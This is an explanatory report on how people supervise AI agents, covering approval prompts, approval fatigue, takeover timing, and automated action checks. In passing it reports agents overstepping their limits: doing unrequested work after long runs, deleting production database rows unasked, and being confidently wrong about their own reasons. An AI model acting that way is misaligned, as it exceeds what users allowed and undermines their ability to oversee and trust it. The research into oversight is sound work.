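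Trust is an attitude, while reliance and checking are behaviour, so a user who trusts an agent may still check its work because the stakes are high. A general inclination to trust does not make somebody a poor supervisor either. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53% of its failures, compared with 19% for low scorers, when the automation's reliability stayed constant. Inferring either trust or carelessness from how often somebody intervenes therefore requires care.

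### What users of a coding agent do

In a February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that more experienced users were more likely to let the agent act without asking permission, but also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on this setting, called full auto-approval, in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns (the work between an instruction and the agent's next stop), while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

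According to Anthropic, users change their oversight strategy as they gain experience. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic found a similar pattern among its business customers, with some form of human involvement in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. The company suggests that complex tasks are impractical to approve step by step and may also come more often from experienced users.

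The agent also stopped on its own. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while people most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32% of interruptions). The agent's questions could reduce how much the user has to check, but only if it asks at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may not. The bookkeeper's agent, for example, would not have asked about its merge rule because it was not uncertain about it.

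Data from outside Anthropic differ on how often the agent asks for clarification. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2%. Users also corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, so most of their visible supervision came after a turn had finished and would not be included in a count of interruptions. These developers were early adopters who shared their work publicly, so they may differ from Anthropic's wider user base.

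Anthropic's June 2026 study of some 400,000 coding sessions, mentioned earlier, looked at users' knowledge of the task instead of their time with the product. The sessions came from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users mostly decided what to do and let the agent decide how. The agent took more actions per prompt when users left more decisions to it, from about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions to about 16 when the agent made over 80% of the planning decisions.

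Experts got more work out of each prompt. A typical novice prompt led to five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Reading that output at 250 words a minute would take the novice two to three minutes and the expert about 13. Experts also did better in sessions that ran into trouble, reaching verified success (success with hard evidence, such as passing tests) in 15% of them, compared with 4% for novices. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without having written any code, while everyone else abandoned 5 to 7%.

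These results are less informative about supervision than they appear. An AI model rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by what the user asked the agent to verify and whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. Supervising well therefore raised a user's expertise rating. The two studies also measure different kinds of experience. Someone who has completed 750 sessions may never have merged a customer database, so the studies together don't show that practice with an agent makes people better at overseeing it.

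### Better supervision or complacency?

Experienced users may have learned where the agent fails and moved their attention there, or they may have become complacent, watching less closely because little has gone wrong so far. The increase in interruptions favours the first explanation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also favours it, reporting that users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of single permission requests. A plan determines much of what the agent does next, so it is sensible to object at that stage, although plans may also contain more to disagree with.

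The evidence from Anthropic's own staff is more ambiguous. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while they went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3. Supervisors who choose carefully what to check would intervene less as the agent improved, but so would complacent ones.

The survey by Wu and colleagues points towards complacency. It found no sign that developers who gave their agents more freedom made up for it with closer review or stronger safeguards, as they might if they were supervising selectively. In 48 of 77 comparisons, developers who granted more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often, and none of 110 comparisons showed a significant link between autonomy and the use of safeguards. Developers of safety-critical systems, who have the most to lose from an error, reported more approval without close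 review than other developers for six of the seven types of action. All of this is self-reported, and *Let the Agent Do It?* cites eye-tracking evidence that code reviewers' behavior differs from their stated intentions.

Baumann and colleagues examined vibe coding sessions, in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that developers kept. Developers corrected or interrupted the agent about as often in these sessions as in others, yet a scanning tool found 0.47 new security weaknesses per thousand lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote the code together. Developers also kept more of what the agent had written, which Baumann and colleagues note could mean better output or less scrutiny. The higher rate of weaknesses makes less scrutiny somewhat more plausible, though people may also choose vibe coding for different projects. Overall, the outside evidence leans modestly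 against the idea that users who give agents more freedom compensate by supervising better.

Usage records alone cannot show how well users supervise an agent, because they show what users did but not which errors they missed. A user who interrupts 9% of turns, always at the right moments, catches most of the errors if the agent goes wrong in 10% of turns, but misses most of them if it goes wrong in 30%. The records also leave out much of the checking, such as limits that users set before they start or tests they run the next day. Some interruptions are not checks. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

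The comparison between new and experienced users also has problems. At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default. A new user could object by refusing a request, whereas a user with auto-approval had to interrupt, so the same objection was counted as a refusal for one and an interruption for the other. Anthropic points out that its experienced users may also have taken on harder tasks, which need more human input. The figures on auto-approval cover only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from typical beginners from the start. In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review of actions the default for most individual and team subscribers, so running without manual approval no longer reveals much about a user's choices.

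Anthropic is also reporting on a product it sells. Its own model classified the sessions, and outsiders cannot inspect the private transcripts behind the figures. The February study advises regulators against requiring people to approve every action. That advice would suit any company that sells agents, though this does not make it wrong. Anthropic discloses several of the weaknesses that count against its preferred interpretation. One of them matters particularly to the bookkeeper. Developers can test software by running it, but in fields such as finance, checking an agent's output may take as much expertise as producing it.

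## When to step in

A user who watches an agent closely can still stop it too late. To intervene, she has to notice a sign that something is wrong, understand what it means, decide what to do and do it, and then her action has to take effect. She prevents the harm only if these five steps together take less time than she has:

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) + *t*(effect) < *T*

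*T* is the time from the first sign to the harm, whether or not anybody sees the sign. Liu and Xu cite a definition of human control with the same requirement, that people can make informed choices "within adequate timeframes".

Suppose a car on a motorway is 80 centimetres from the edge of its lane and drifting towards it at 20 centimetres a second, so the driver has four seconds to act before the car reaches the edge. Now suppose the bookkeeper's firm lets the agent email the invoices without her approval, and the merge rule appears in the agent's log 90 seconds before it sends the first email. These times are invented but plausible.

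| Step | Driver watching the road | Driver reading a message | Bookkeeper watching the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.8 s | 2.6 s | 10 s |
| Understand | 0.7 s | 1.0 s | 180 s |
| Decide | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | 30 s |
| Act | 0.4 s | 0.4 s | 5 s |
| Take effect | 0.6 s | 0.6 s | 15 s |
| **Time needed** | **2.8 s** | **4.9 s** | **240 s** |
| **Time available** | **4 s** | **4 s** | **90 s** |

The bookkeeper is looking at the log but still fails, because she needs three minutes to work out what the rule does to her customers. If she instead presses stop as soon as the line looks odd and reads it afterwards, she needs only 30 seconds. This works because the merge is finished and no email has left, so a pause does little harm. A driver in moving traffic can't pause like this. The firm can also lengthen *T* by holding all outgoing emails for an hour, which would give the bookkeeper time to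 understand the rule before any are sent.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, sorts interventions by mental effort, using the example of a car that parks itself. The easiest is to halt the car while a group of preschoolers passes and then let it resume. Taking over the steering is harder, and so is temporarily changing a rule, such as making the car turn sooner to stay off the soil around a tree. In Herrmann's scheme, every intervention expires by itself, so the user does not have to remember to hand control back.

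Some machines act too fast for a person to step in. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter from a professional society for regulatory specialists, gives the example of a robot for eye surgery. It may be safer to keep the surgeon out of immediate control of the robot and rely on continuous oversight and periodic reviews afterwards.

### Out of the loop

People who hand a task to automation become slower at taking it back, which engineers call the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had an expert system, an early kind of AI program, partly or wholly take over a navigation task. When the system failed, people had to make the decisions themselves. Slower decisions after the failure were associated with low situation awareness, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on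 how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on a problem to passively following a solution they were given.

This loss affects some kinds of awareness more than others. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) cites the experiment to support the claim that someone monitoring passively can remain aware of basic information but understand less of what it means.

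Supervisors also notice fewer problems, especially when they have other work. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes a flight simulation in which people caught over 70% of engine faults when they monitored the engines by hand. They caught far fewer when automation monitored the engines and they also had to steer and manage fuel. The drop did not occur when supervising the automation was their only job, but an office worker who supervises an agent usually has other work. Trained crews can miss problems too. The paper also mentions an Eastern Airlines jet that crashed in clear weather while its crew concentrated on a red warning light and failed to notice that the autopilot had disengaged.

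Operators do not necessarily use free time to supervise. In another simulator study that Gouraud and colleagues review, pilots who had more automation and nothing to do tended to think about unrelated matters instead of planning the rest of the flight.

Mica Endsley later generalised these findings into what she calls the automation conundrum. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), she writes that as automation becomes more reliable and covers more of the task, its overseers become less likely to know what they need to know and to be able to take over. Better automation can still be safer overall. If an agent fails on 1% of jobs instead of 10%, and its user rescues 40% of those failures in time instead of 80%, unrescued failures still fall from 2% of jobs to 0.6%, though the user is less prepared for the failures that remain.

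### Taking back the wheel

Researchers have timed far more takeovers in driving than in office work. With *partial automation*, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching. With *conditional automation*, she may read or write emails until the car signals her to take over. Most of the studies below measure time from such a signal, so they apply only loosely to partial automation, where the driver should already be watching, which helps, but may have to spot the problem without a signal.

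*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, reports an analysis of 520 takeover cases from the literature. Takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds overall, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A separate set of 1,143 cases from four manufacturers averaged 1.14 seconds. The review found no consensus on a single takeover time for all situations. The drivers differed in age and in what they were occupied with, traffic was light or heavy, and the request to take over came as a sound, a visual signal or a vibration.

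After reacting to a takeover request, a driver also needs time to regain control of the car. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* (Li, Xuan and Li, 2023) divides a takeover into reaction, control and recovery. In the 540 takeovers analysed in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 195 metres in those seven seconds. Reaction times were fairly uniform, between about 2 and 5.5 seconds, and neither visibility nor the gap to the vehicle ahead changed them significantly. The time drivers took to regain control varied much more, from 0.05 seconds to more than 21 seconds.

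That spread matters more for safety than the averages do. In *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, response times did not differ significantly between men and women. The average driver responded after 3.98 seconds, but the slowest took 16.30. A car that allows four seconds would give many drivers too little time.

Drivers who get more warning respond more slowly but better. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* summarises one experiment in which reactions were fastest with three seconds' notice but safest and least demanding with seven. In another experiment, drivers were most aware of the situation with 16 to 30 seconds' notice. A fast response may therefore mean the driver acted before she understood the situation.

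Tests of actual cars suggest some give much less notice than that. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports on two cars in situations their lane-keeping could not handle. One issued a takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. The paper treats 2.72 seconds as the minimum for a safe takeover, but that figure is an average, so many drivers would need longer. A driver of either car would have to notice the drift herself, long before the request.

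It is doubtful that drivers pay that much attention, and they may be poor judges of how much they pay. Endsley cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency and 21% reported relying on it too much. Both effects can be real, because a driver who doesn't have to steer can look around more at some moments and lose concentration at others, and she may not know which is happening. Endsley also cites an analysis of 37 studies in which people's estimates of their own situation awareness corresponded very poorly to objective measurements.

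The numbers apply less directly to agents than they may seem to. *Humanwashing* (2026) distinguishes an *information loop*, which keeps a person aware of what is happening, from a *control loop*, which lets her act on it, and argues that the loops of physical machines have no real equivalent in systems that make decisions. A driver who takes the wheel immediately sees how the car responds. If the bookkeeper halts her agent, the merged database stays as it was, and she has to find out separately which accounts are wrong. With agents, too, a person probably needs time to understand the situation as well as time to react, and this time probably varies widely between people.

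### How experienced developers oversee agents

A person can step in on an agent's work long before anything goes wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, by Shipi Dhanorkar, Samir Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu of Microsoft, shows how people do this in their daily work. The researchers interviewed 17 experienced software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 used agents every day. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to take part. The other five described similar experiences, but nearly all worked at well-funded technology firms where the cost of running an agent hardly mattered. The study divides oversight into stages by time partly because the interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a run.

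Oversight began before the developers gave the agent a task. Some wrote a standing file of instructions about the project or a list of things the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control over what the agent did. Most relied on prompts for single tasks, although the more experienced developers thought standing instructions largely determined the quality of the work. One developer used an agent that another team had set up, and did not choose its underlying model. Others did not know what happened to the data they gave the agent.

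Developers could next step in while planning the work with the agent. They asked it for a plan, questioned the plan ("why do you think we need two classes?") and revised it before any code existed. They also split large tasks into small ones that they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the few crucial lines themselves. One had learned to do this after leaving an agent alone on a project. The agent made an important technical decision in one part and a different one hours later, which left him with a "hodgepodge".

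Developers found it hard to know how much to spell out. One gave the example of a program for a journey from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent might fix the length of the stop, when a good programmer would let the user set it. Developers couldn't always tell in advance which such details an agent would miss, and at some point explaining took more work than the agent saved. An older experiment also gives some reason for caution about joint planning. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, had 30 students clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the centre, with ten different divisions of work between student and computer. The students cleared the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out, and fewer when both worked out the strategy together. But the game left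 only seconds for planning, whereas a developer can spend half an hour on a plan.

Live monitoring, the main subject of research on drivers and pilots, was rare. Most of the developers never followed the agent's reasoning as it worked, and the others only glanced at it. Dhanorkar and her colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small. In production software, a typical run lasted from a few dozen seconds to a minute, so there was little to watch. Developers who saw an agent go wrong found it hard to correct midway. One said that giving the agent new context did not get it back on track, so he had to stop it, change his prompt and start again. People who give agents longer tasks may have more reason to watch, but the interviews provide little evidence about them.

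Most oversight took place after the run. For code that had to fit into a larger system, one developer read and approved every line, while another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations that nobody would build on. Reviewing was hard because the developers had not written the code. One spent quite some time finding out how the code worked just to change a font size. Each correction also required another full review, since the agent might have changed other things.

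To get through this work, the developers used four shortcuts. The right-hand column shows how each could miss the bookkeeper's merge rule.

| Shortcut | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as a record of what it did | The plan says "remove duplicates", and the agent chooses the matching rule later. |
| Treating passed tests as proof that the work is correct | No test compares the merged accounts with the firm's real customers. |
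| Skimming the output, explanations and summaries | The half-page summary does not mention the rule. |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground | The bookkeeper cannot read database code, so she assumes that it is right. |

The last shortcut is the riskiest, because people use it when they are least able to notice an error. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, which is reasonable unless both make the same mistake. Both might easily match customers by name and postcode, for example.

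Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and the workload they describe supports this. But they did not measure how many errors got through, so we don't know which shortcuts are safe enough to keep.

### Early interruptions and late repairs

Stepping in early requires an interruption, which is wasted effort if nothing was wrong. If something was wrong, waiting usually makes the repair larger because the agent builds on its mistake. If *q* is the chance that a worry is justified and *i* is the effort an interruption takes, stepping in early is worthwhile when *q* × (late repair effort − early repair effort) is greater than *i*.

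Suppose the bookkeeper sees the merge rule at step 60. Checking it takes her five minutes, and correcting it then would take five more. If she waits until the invoices are ready but unsent, the correction takes 30 minutes, so interrupting now is worthwhile only if there is at least a 20% chance that the rule is wrong. If she would otherwise learn of the error from customers and spend three hours on credit notes and apologies, a 3% chance is enough.

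A vague suspicion is therefore a poor reason to interrupt work that she can easily redo, but a good reason to stop the agent just before it sends something. Waiting until then also gives her more to look at. She may get absorbed in her own work and forget, so it is safer to set the pause as soon as she becomes suspicious.

The developers had trouble redirecting an agent midway, so late interruptions waste more work than this calculation assumes. If stopping means starting again, a late interruption loses a minute of work on a one-minute task and most of an hour on an hour-long one. This is a good argument for small tasks, though each new task adds a plan to discuss and a result to review. Herrmann argues that intervention should be an exception, and that if users have to step in routinely, it would be better to replace or reconfigure the system. For example, the bookkeeper could add a one-sentence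 standing instruction never to merge accounts with different tax numbers. But she would have to think of it beforehand, and the students who regretted their agent's email show how hard it is to foresee such problems.

### Can the agent say when it needs help?

A car's takeover request and an agent's clarifying question both spare the user from having to notice the problem, which is the step that inattention lengthens most. In the usage data, coding agents do ask such questions, though the sources give different rates.

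The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found their agents' explanations of themselves unreliable. One estimated that his agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and it was "very confident, so you don't get to know". Developers instead looked for outward signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run or conversation. One noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, his agent started doing things he hadn't asked for. These interviews are more than a year old, and newer models may be better at signalling trouble.

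An agent's signals can be useful even if it doesn't flag all of its errors. Suppose it makes an error in 10% of jobs, and a user who watches it catches half of them, so 5% of jobs go wrong. If the agent flags 80% of its errors in time and she stops watching altogether, only 2% go wrong. If it flags 30%, 7% do. Relying on the signals alone is an improvement only if the agent flags a larger share of its errors than she would have caught. She would do best to keep watching as well, but the research on complacency suggests that her attention would fade as the signals proved useful. She also can't easily learn what share the agent flags, because she is least likely to hear about the errors it misses.

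Agents are probably better at signalling a missing file than a mistake they don't suspect, such as the merge rule. Their questions may even mislead the people supervising them. If the bookkeeper's agent asks which date format she prefers for the invoices, it will seem careful, and she may assume that it would also have asked about anything more important. Endsley similarly warns that the more naturally an AI system communicates, the harder people find it to judge how far to trust it.

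The firm can have ordinary code pause the agent before every email to a customer, instead of relying on the agent to stop when it has doubts. The bookkeeper would then have to decide each time whether the agent may continue.

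## Approving an agent's actions one by one

An *approval prompt* is an agent's request for permission to carry out one action. The software around the agent waits for the user to allow the action, refuse it or, in many products, allow all actions of that kind from then on. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code used to require approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file.

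Approving an agent's actions one by one lets a person stop any action before it happens. Because the agent waits, she can't respond too late, as a driver can. If the bookkeeper's firm paused the agent before every email, she would have the authority and the controls to stop each of the 900 invoices, so her oversight would be possible but hardly feasible. At half a minute per invoice, checking them all would take seven and a half hours. At two seconds each, she could finish in half an hour, but she would read little more than the customer's name.

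Many approval prompts also show too little for users to judge the action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, most prompts in commercial products consist of a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

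### Hits, misses and false alarms

Every answer to a prompt has one of four outcomes.

| | The action is dangerous | The action is safe |
|---|---|---|
| **The user refuses** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The user approves** | Miss | Correct approval |

A user who refuses everything never misses, and one who approves everything never raises a false alarm, so neither rate means much without the other. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use for decisions like this and which Gaube and colleagues apply to monitoring AI, combines the two rates to separate two causes of a miss. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell dangerous requests from safe ones. The *threshold* is how suspicious a request has to look before she refuses it. If *H* is the share of dangerous actions she refuses and *F* the share of safe ones she refuses, then

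sensitivity *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and threshold *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

where z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Someone with a *d′* of 0 cannot tell the two kinds of request apart. Someone with a positive *c* leans towards approving.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each decide whether to approve 12 proposed actions. Half of the actions broke a restriction that the user in the scenario had set. Four groups of 20 saw different prompts. The values of *d′* and *c* below come from each group's pooled answers.

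| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions refused | Safe actions refused | *d′* | *c* | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 8% | 1.3 | 0.8 | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 23 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.3 | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 76% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 33 s |

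Volunteers with fuller prompts were better at telling the actions apart and more willing to refuse, so some misses come from missing information rather than carelessness. The last arrangement may be no better than the plain log, because the difference in unsafe approvals could be due to chance. Of the 30 actions where the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, each of these two groups approved seven. The bookkeeper's invoices are a case of this kind. Emailing an invoice to a customer is what she asked for, but the mistake was made much earlier in the run, at step 60.

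People outside the software industry did about as well in a different experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. Their decisions depended heavily on the action, with 12% refusing an unrequested call to the airport and 79% refusing a public post about the user's trip.

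A second group in Yan's experiment set standing rules first and then faced about 11 prompts instead of 18. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. The comparison is imperfect because each person's rules determined which actions they saw, and Yan did not randomly assign everyone in this group. But it does not support the idea that people automatically take more care when they get fewer prompts. Participants felt in control under every arrangement, including the least protective one.

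### Long watches and rare dangers

In both experiments, people made about a dozen decisions and often encountered bad actions. Someone who answers approval prompts all day has to stay alert for much longer to catch bad actions that are much rarer.

Psychologists began to study this problem during the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how Norman Mackworth recreated the operators' work in a laboratory. Observers watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps and had to report an occasional double jump. Over a two-hour watch, their detection rate dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that, a decline known as the *vigilance decrement*. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that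 a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or even remove the decline, but urging the observers to pay attention had no effect. Reminding staff to read carefully after a bad approval would therefore probably do little to prevent another.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. In 1963, one team attributed the missed signals to a higher threshold for reporting them and another to lower sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate stress another possibility, that observers stop attending for a while. A daydreaming observer reports fewer real signals and fewer false ones, which in the data looks much like a higher threshold combined with lower sensitivity. In Hemmerich and colleagues' review, recent studies most consistently link the decline to a higher threshold and to lapses of attention. The cause matters for approval prompts because clearer wording can help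 a user who is unsure but not one who has stopped reading.

People miss rare targets more often, even when they haven't been watching for long. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, summarised in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose sharply, but their ability to tell images with a target from those without did not reliably change. The shift in threshold was about as large among professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, as among novices. It may be smaller than the average suggests, because smaller studies tended to find larger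 shifts.

A higher threshold is partly sensible. Suppose *p* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *r* the cost of a needless refusal and *L* the loss from a dangerous action. To keep the total cost low, a user should refuse when

(chance that a dangerous request would look like this) ÷ (chance that a safe one would) > (1 − *p*)/*p* × *r*/*L*

If half of all requests are dangerous, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1. If only one in 1,000 is dangerous, the ratio is 999, so she needs far stronger evidence to justify refusing. A large enough potential loss can offset this. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a needless refusal wastes one minute. If a dangerous action would lose her half an hour, she should refuse only when a dangerous action is at least 33 times as likely as a safe one to produce a request that looks like this. If it would lose her ten hours, 1.7 times is enough. A user who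 has grown reluctant to refuse after hundreds of harmless prompts may stay reluctant when the potential loss grows.

Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after each answer whether it was right. Approval prompts may provide a crude version of this feedback, since nothing goes wrong after almost every approval. This extrapolates from searching images to reading requests, and some harm from an approval is discovered only much later.

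### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that follows many routine approval prompts. Among the practitioners who answered questions about permissions in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 people, only three read prompts carefully, and 13 chose "always allow" just to get rid of them.

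In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Even among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and face more prompts.

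Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users click through by reflex. On its own, the approval rate is weak evidence of this, because if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve about 99.9% of them. The contrast with plans, of which users reject 39%, is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a plan covers many actions. If each action has an independent 3% chance of being objectionable, a plan for 16 actions has a 39% chance of containing at least one that is. These figures are therefore consistent with users reviewing actions and plans equally carefully.

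Users' efforts to avoid prompts are more informative. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Automatic approval is also more common among experienced users. But finding out whether people read the prompts they do answer requires showing them a dangerous one.

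### One dangerous prompt per session

Anthropic did this in an experiment published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what was presented to them as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

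The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automated check, a model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers blocked six that the check had allowed, so 110 got past both. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone.

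People also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue within the session could explain this fall, but not why people let through about five in six dangerous commands when they had seen few prompts. They may already have had a habit of clicking through prompts, or they may never have expected anything dangerous.

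To illustrate what these rates could mean in use, assume that one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous action, so 100,000 prompts include 100 dangerous actions. The right-hand column is rougher than the others. It assumes that users reject 3% of prompts, as they do in ordinary use for whatever reason, and that the check blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as an earlier version did among 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff.

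| | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions let through | Safe actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 14 | 86 | about 3,000 |
| **Automated check** | 89 | 11 | about 400 |

At five seconds a prompt, people would spend about 139 hours on these answers, or about ten hours for each dangerous action they stopped. The check is also far from perfect, since more than four in five of the actions it stopped would be safe. On 52 real cases where Claude had gone further than its user wanted, the earlier version missed 17%, which Anthropic called "the honest number". At that rate, 17 of the 100 dangerous actions would get through instead of 11.

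### What the experiment leaves open

The testers had little reason to care whether a command was destructive, because they were working in an environment built for a study and had nothing to lose. A developer who approves such a command on her own project can lose weeks of work. In the terms used earlier for deciding when a check is worthwhile, the testers' *L* was close to zero. Some may have recognised the danger and assumed, correctly, that nothing would happen. Knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful, but they probably expected it to be about their coding.

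The decline over the session is also less certain than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the figures for early and late prompts come from different people. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to make the switch. If it was based on time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would include more of the fastest clickers. Anthropic also does not report how often testers or the check refused harmless requests in the experiment, so we can't separate the testers' ability to recognize danger from their readiness to refuse.

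Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Unlike the testers, these users had real work at stake. But nobody assigned them to a mode, and people with riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

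The comparison is also little help in judging which mode is safer overall, because Anthropic does not publish how often the safety system flags sessions in each mode. If, hypothetically, it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automated ones, making manual approval slightly safer.

Anthropic also had a product to launch. It published the results in the article announcing that the automated check would become the default, and the experiment used the kind of commands that the check is meant to stop. However, the company's earlier article said that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and the August announcement still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

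These objections could not easily reverse a margin of 800 to six, at least when the commands are blatantly dangerous and the people have little at stake. The 13.6% figure probably underestimates how well a careful engineer would do on her own live system. The size of the underestimate is unknown because nobody has published the same test on people doing their own work. The case for handing such checks to machines also depends on more than this comparison.

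### Players who expected threats

A browser game gives an idea of how well people spot dangerous commands when they are looking for them. scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* introduced the game, a one-minute test in which the player approves or denies a coding agent's commands. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports results from more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. The game warned players about threats, which made up about 34% of the commands. The average player missed a third of the threats, while Anthropic's testers missed 86%.

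Players did best on the most obviously destructive commands, catching 88.3% of them, about the same share as Anthropic's automated check caught in its own test. The two tests used different commands, but both sets were meant to be recognisable. If we assume that people catch 88% of dangerous commands when they read the prompt and none when they don't, Anthropic's testers behaved as if they had read about one prompt in six or seven, and one in 18 after 50 prompts.

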